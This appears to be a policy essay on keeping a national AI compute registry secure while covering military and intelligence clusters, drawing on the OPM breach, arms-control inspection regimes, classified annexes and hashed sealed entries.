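The personnel records came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the civilian agency that manages federal employment. A hacker used a contractor's credentials to enter its network and plant malware, which went unnoticed until April 2015. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* reports that the theft affected 4.2 million current and former employees and exposed background information that another 21.5 million people had given for security clearances. The thieves also took the fingerprints of 5.6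 million people. A data center's owner cannot change its address after a leak, just as people cannot change their fingerprints.

In their report, Republicans on the House oversight committee blamed the agency's leaders, who had neglected basic precautions despite years of warnings from its inspector general. They called the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*. The committee's Democrats considered the report incomplete. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that the agency's logs were so poor that nobody will ever know for certain which documents the hackers took. The agency spent $2 million on cybersecurity in 2015, a small fraction of what other agencies spent, according to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly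 All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016).

Intelligence agencies have lost secrets too. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017. The CIA's own investigators called its daily security practices "woefully lax". Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the agency did not realize anything was missing until WikiLeaks announced it. The investigators wrote that the CIA might still not have known if a foreign government had quietly received the files instead.

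These two cases suggest that a list's safety depends more on how many people and computers can access it than on whether its keeper is civilian. OPM had to serve many investigators and contractors, whereas a registry of a few hundred military clusters could be kept on one isolated computer in a guarded room.

The government did not trust OPM to fix the problem alone. In 2016 it assigned the Pentagon to build and secure the computer systems for background checks, while OPM kept running the checks. In 2019 it moved the checks to the Pentagon too, partly because of a huge backlog. A registry could copy the 2016 arrangement, with civilians managing the entries on a system run by the Pentagon. The civilians would need their own protected copy, since the Pentagon could otherwise change an entry without their knowledge.

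### What can outsiders already see?

| Registry field | What a rival can learn without the registry |
|---|---|
| Existence | Most sites above about 10 megawatts, unless the owner hides them |
| Location | The exact site, once someone has found it |
| Power | A fairly close estimate |
| Type and number of chips | A rough estimate |
| Networking | Very little |
| Workload | Almost nothing |
| User | Sometimes a name, from contracts and leases |

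Large data centers are hard to hide because their chips need so much cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that researchers can spot the massive chillers in satellite images and use them, along with permits and hardware specifications, to estimate a site's capacity. Epoch publishes its estimates. The research company SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Researchers can study foreign sites too, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 study of a Huawei data center in China. A government with its own spy satellites can presumably make better estimates.

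Data centers become much harder to detect below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container. These size limits come from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

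An owner can also hide a larger cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the sea floor as a hiding place, but an ordinary industrial building or an underground hall would be easier to use.

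A spy who stole an electric utility's customer records would get a list of candidates but would still need other evidence to pick out the AI clusters. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, chip factories and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts.

A site's power use gives only a rough idea of how many chips it has. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Nebraska site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, because newer chips do much more computing with the same power. A rival that knew only that a military site used 237 megawatts could place the site's capacity anywhere from about 200,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. The rival would therefore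 learn something new from an official chip count, and might also use it to correct its estimates for other sites.

Networking is even harder to judge from outside. Epoch AI's *Data centers* groups neighboring buildings into one entry if they share an owner or operator, but notes that they "may or may not be networked together".

The sensitive fields are the workload and the user. Even for the Omaha site, which is not secret, Epoch marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Military users are sometimes public, as with the NSA's contract with HPE, but the number of chips each intelligence agency rents is not. A workload could reveal what an agency is trying to do, and it doesn't show up in satellite images. Inspectors with electricity meters would also find it difficult to identify the work if the operator tried to disguise it, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements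 About AI Development*. That makes a ban on training harder to enforce, but it also means that an agency can let a registrar read its meter without revealing much.

A basic registry needs neither of these fields. It could list the company that owns a cluster, the site, the power and the chips without recording the customer. The registry would have to leave the customer question off every form, because an entry marked "customer withheld" would strongly suggest that the customer is an intelligence agency.

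Listing a 100-megawatt military site would mostly confirm what rivals already know, but listing a 1-megawatt site in an ordinary office building could expose it for the first time. A registry could therefore list each large cluster separately and combine the small ones into a single total.

### A separate channel for military sites

The United States already divides its reporting this way for chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, countries declare certain chemical activities to an international body in The Hague and accept its inspectors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purposes of the Convention and CWCR* sets out the Commerce Department's reporting rules for American facilities. These rules exclude Defense and Energy Department sites, and any other agency can opt out by notifying the State Department's coordinating office.

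The excluded sites still have to meet the treaty's requirements. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, the Defense and Energy Departments are the "lead agencies" for declarations and inspections at their own sites, including those that contractors run. Commerce is responsible for private sites. The State Department handles contact between these departments and the international body.

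If the Pentagon filed its chip figures separately, the civilian office that dealt with companies would not see military entries, and another office could still combine the two sets of figures. This would prove only that the Pentagon had filed something. The Pentagon could leave out a cluster, and the civilian office would have no records of its own to compare with the filing. The chemical rules make it less likely that neither office covers a site, because they give Commerce every site that no government agency owns or leases. A similar rule would put a cloud company's own data centers on the civilian list, even if all their customers were intelligence agencies.

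### Inspecting a site without seeing everything

Managed access lets inspectors into a secret site while the host hides whatever they do not need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives detailed rules for managed access when one country requests a challenge inspection of another. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of entering all of them.

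The host may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the doorway.

Most of this would work in a data hall. The host could turn off the screens and cover labels showing which program owns each rack, and inspectors could still count the racks and read the electricity meter. Suppose a site has 40 halls and the agency has given false figures for four of them. If inspectors choose ten halls at random, they have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. Visiting 20 halls would raise the chance to about 95%.

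Managed access lets inspectors confirm the number of chips in the chosen halls without learning what the chips are used for or who uses them. An agency could cheat by moving chips before the inspectors reached them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. During that time, inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search staff or their private cars. A car can carry many AI chips, but moving thousands that way would be slow, and the empty racks would be hard to explain.

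No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so it is unclear how well these rules would work in a real dispute. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives countries no such right.

### Leaving sites out, or keeping them confidential

Nuclear inspections in the United States follow a much more permissive rule. The Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, gives the IAEA more information about American nuclear activities and more access to them. But it keeps the 1980 agreement's exclusion for anything of "direct national security significance", and the United States alone decides what qualifies. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department told the Senate that there would be undeclared material and activities, some at civilian sites, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

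Congress strengthened the exclusion in 2006. A law in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* bars the government from declaring any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening it to inspection under the protocol.

The exclusion lets an agency lawfully leave out an entire site, so the agency has little need to cheat and nothing about the site can be verified. This did not defeat the protocol's purpose, because the United States joined mainly to persuade other countries to accept the same inspections and to show that American companies would bear them too. In a compute registry, the same exclusion would leave an unknown number of chips out of the material balance. One rule for Pentagon contractors is still worth copying. When a contractor has to report something under the protocol, the official in charge of the program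 must either work out how inspectors could visit or justify the exclusion in writing. A registrar could at least count such justifications.

The START I arms treaty took almost the opposite approach. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their missile bases and other nuclear sites. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, the United States did not normally classify such information about its own sites, but the Soviet Union did not want the public to see its information. The two governments therefore kept both sets confidential. They generally gave coordinates only to the nearest minute (about a nautical mile of latitude) because the Soviet Union worried that greater precision might have military value.

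So each country had given its main enemy what was almost a target list. New START, which took effect in 2011, also barred the public release of coordinates, site diagrams and the identifying numbers of individual weapons unless both sides agreed. *Where is the New START data* (2011) points out that the treaty let each country publish other data about its own forces.

Confidential coordinates would hide AI clusters from terrorists, activists and smaller states but not from the other party to the treaty, which could aim its satellites at each declared site and ask about any left off the list. A government could still cheat by hiding chips inside a declared building, since a satellite cannot count them. Data centers also lack the thick concrete that protects missile silos, so a country might reasonably be more reluctant to hand over the addresses of buildings that one cheap drone could damage.

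A chip might eventually be able to prove roughly where it is without giving an address. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that answer signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Current chips probably need better protection first, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

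### Totals, annexes and cleared staff

The simplest way to protect individual sites is to publish only a total. American intelligence agencies long resisted publishing even their combined budget. The CIA's director disclosed totals for 1997 ($26.6 billion) and 1998, then stopped because he thought a series of totals would reveal trends. The law has required a figure every year since 2007. The agencies still do not publish most of the details, which suggests that a total can be public without revealing every item in it.

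Reporting only the total number of chips would keep every site, agency and workload secret. The total would prove nothing unless someone checked it against sales records, since the agencies could choose whatever number made the material balance add up. Frequent totals could reveal a big purchase, since a jump of 60,000 chips soon after a known delivery would be easy to interpret. A yearly figure rounded to the nearest 50,000 would reveal less, but it could hide a cluster of up to 25,000 chips.

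Congress can receive more detail in a classified annex, a secret attachment to a public document. The Senate received the START I coordinates and diagrams this way, along with a classified analysis. A registry's annex could list every military cluster, and cleared legislators could compare the list with the budgets they had approved to find any cluster that was funded but not listed. An agency could cheat by moving ordinary clusters into the annex to avoid public attention, or by giving a site a vague name that nobody questioned. To discourage this, the public registry should state how many chips the annex covers.

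A unit with security clearances inside the registry office could do more than legislators, who have little time to check serial numbers. The NRC and NTIA already have staff who handle secret nuclear and radio records. A similar unit for chips would keep military entries from the rest of the office but could compare them with sales reports and visit the sites. It could then certify publicly that it had checked the military total. An agency could undermine the unit by delaying clearances or by lending it staff who expected to return. A theft from the unit would also do more harm than a leaked total, because its files would hold every military entry.

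### Sealed entries

Cryptography would let an agency commit to an entry now and reveal it later. The agency would run the entry through a public formula that produces a short code, called a hash. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the entry, and even a small change to the entry produces a different hash. The registry office would store only the hashes. If a dispute arose years later, the agency could hand over one entry, and the office could rerun the formula to check that nobody had altered it.

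A spy who suspected that an entry had the form "Fort Bliss, 40,000 chips" could hash that phrase with every chip count up to a million and look for a match. The agency could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. If it made a separate entry for each rack, it would also have to add empty entries, because the number of hashes would otherwise reveal the number of racks.

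Sealed entries hide their contents until the agency opens them. Opening an entry proves that the agency has not changed it since sealing it, but not that it was true. To check that, inspectors could ask the agency to open a random sample of entries and then visit the racks. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. But if the agency left 20,000 chips out of the registry, sampling entries would not reveal it. To catch that, inspectors would have to choose racks first and then ask for the matching entries, and they would still miss any building they did not know about.

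In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data center, so that an auditor could check what the cluster is doing. The auditor could later demand the original data behind some of the hashes and, without reading it, have it checked in a secure facility. Checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one in every thousand. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

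The design assumes a data center that answers requests from outside customers, and guards would have to make sure no data left the site by another route. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for undeclared clusters to others. An intelligence agency might also object to storing years of its own secret traffic so that an auditor could ask for it. A registry that only counts chips would not need a device that stores traffic.

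### Why researchers want AI clusters off sensitive bases

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities because inspections there could leak secrets. An inspector sent to count chips may pass aircraft, antennas or weapons stores on the way to the data hall. The base commander would have a good reason to restrict the visit, but a cheating government could give the same reason, and inspectors kept outside could not tell whether it was honest.

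The paper also recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computing. An inspector may want to check a chip count against the building's electricity use, which is much harder if other machines on the same meter also use a lot of power. The paper estimates that both measures are highly feasible and would take one to two years.

The US Army's plan for data centers at nine bases goes against this advice, though not every part of a base is sensitive. The Air Force intends to move fences so that data center staff can avoid base security, which would also help inspectors. If a fence can't be moved, the lease could require a separate entrance and an electricity meter that inspectors can read without crossing the rest of the base. For a machine already inside a weapons laboratory, such as El Capitan, inspectors would have to rely on managed access.
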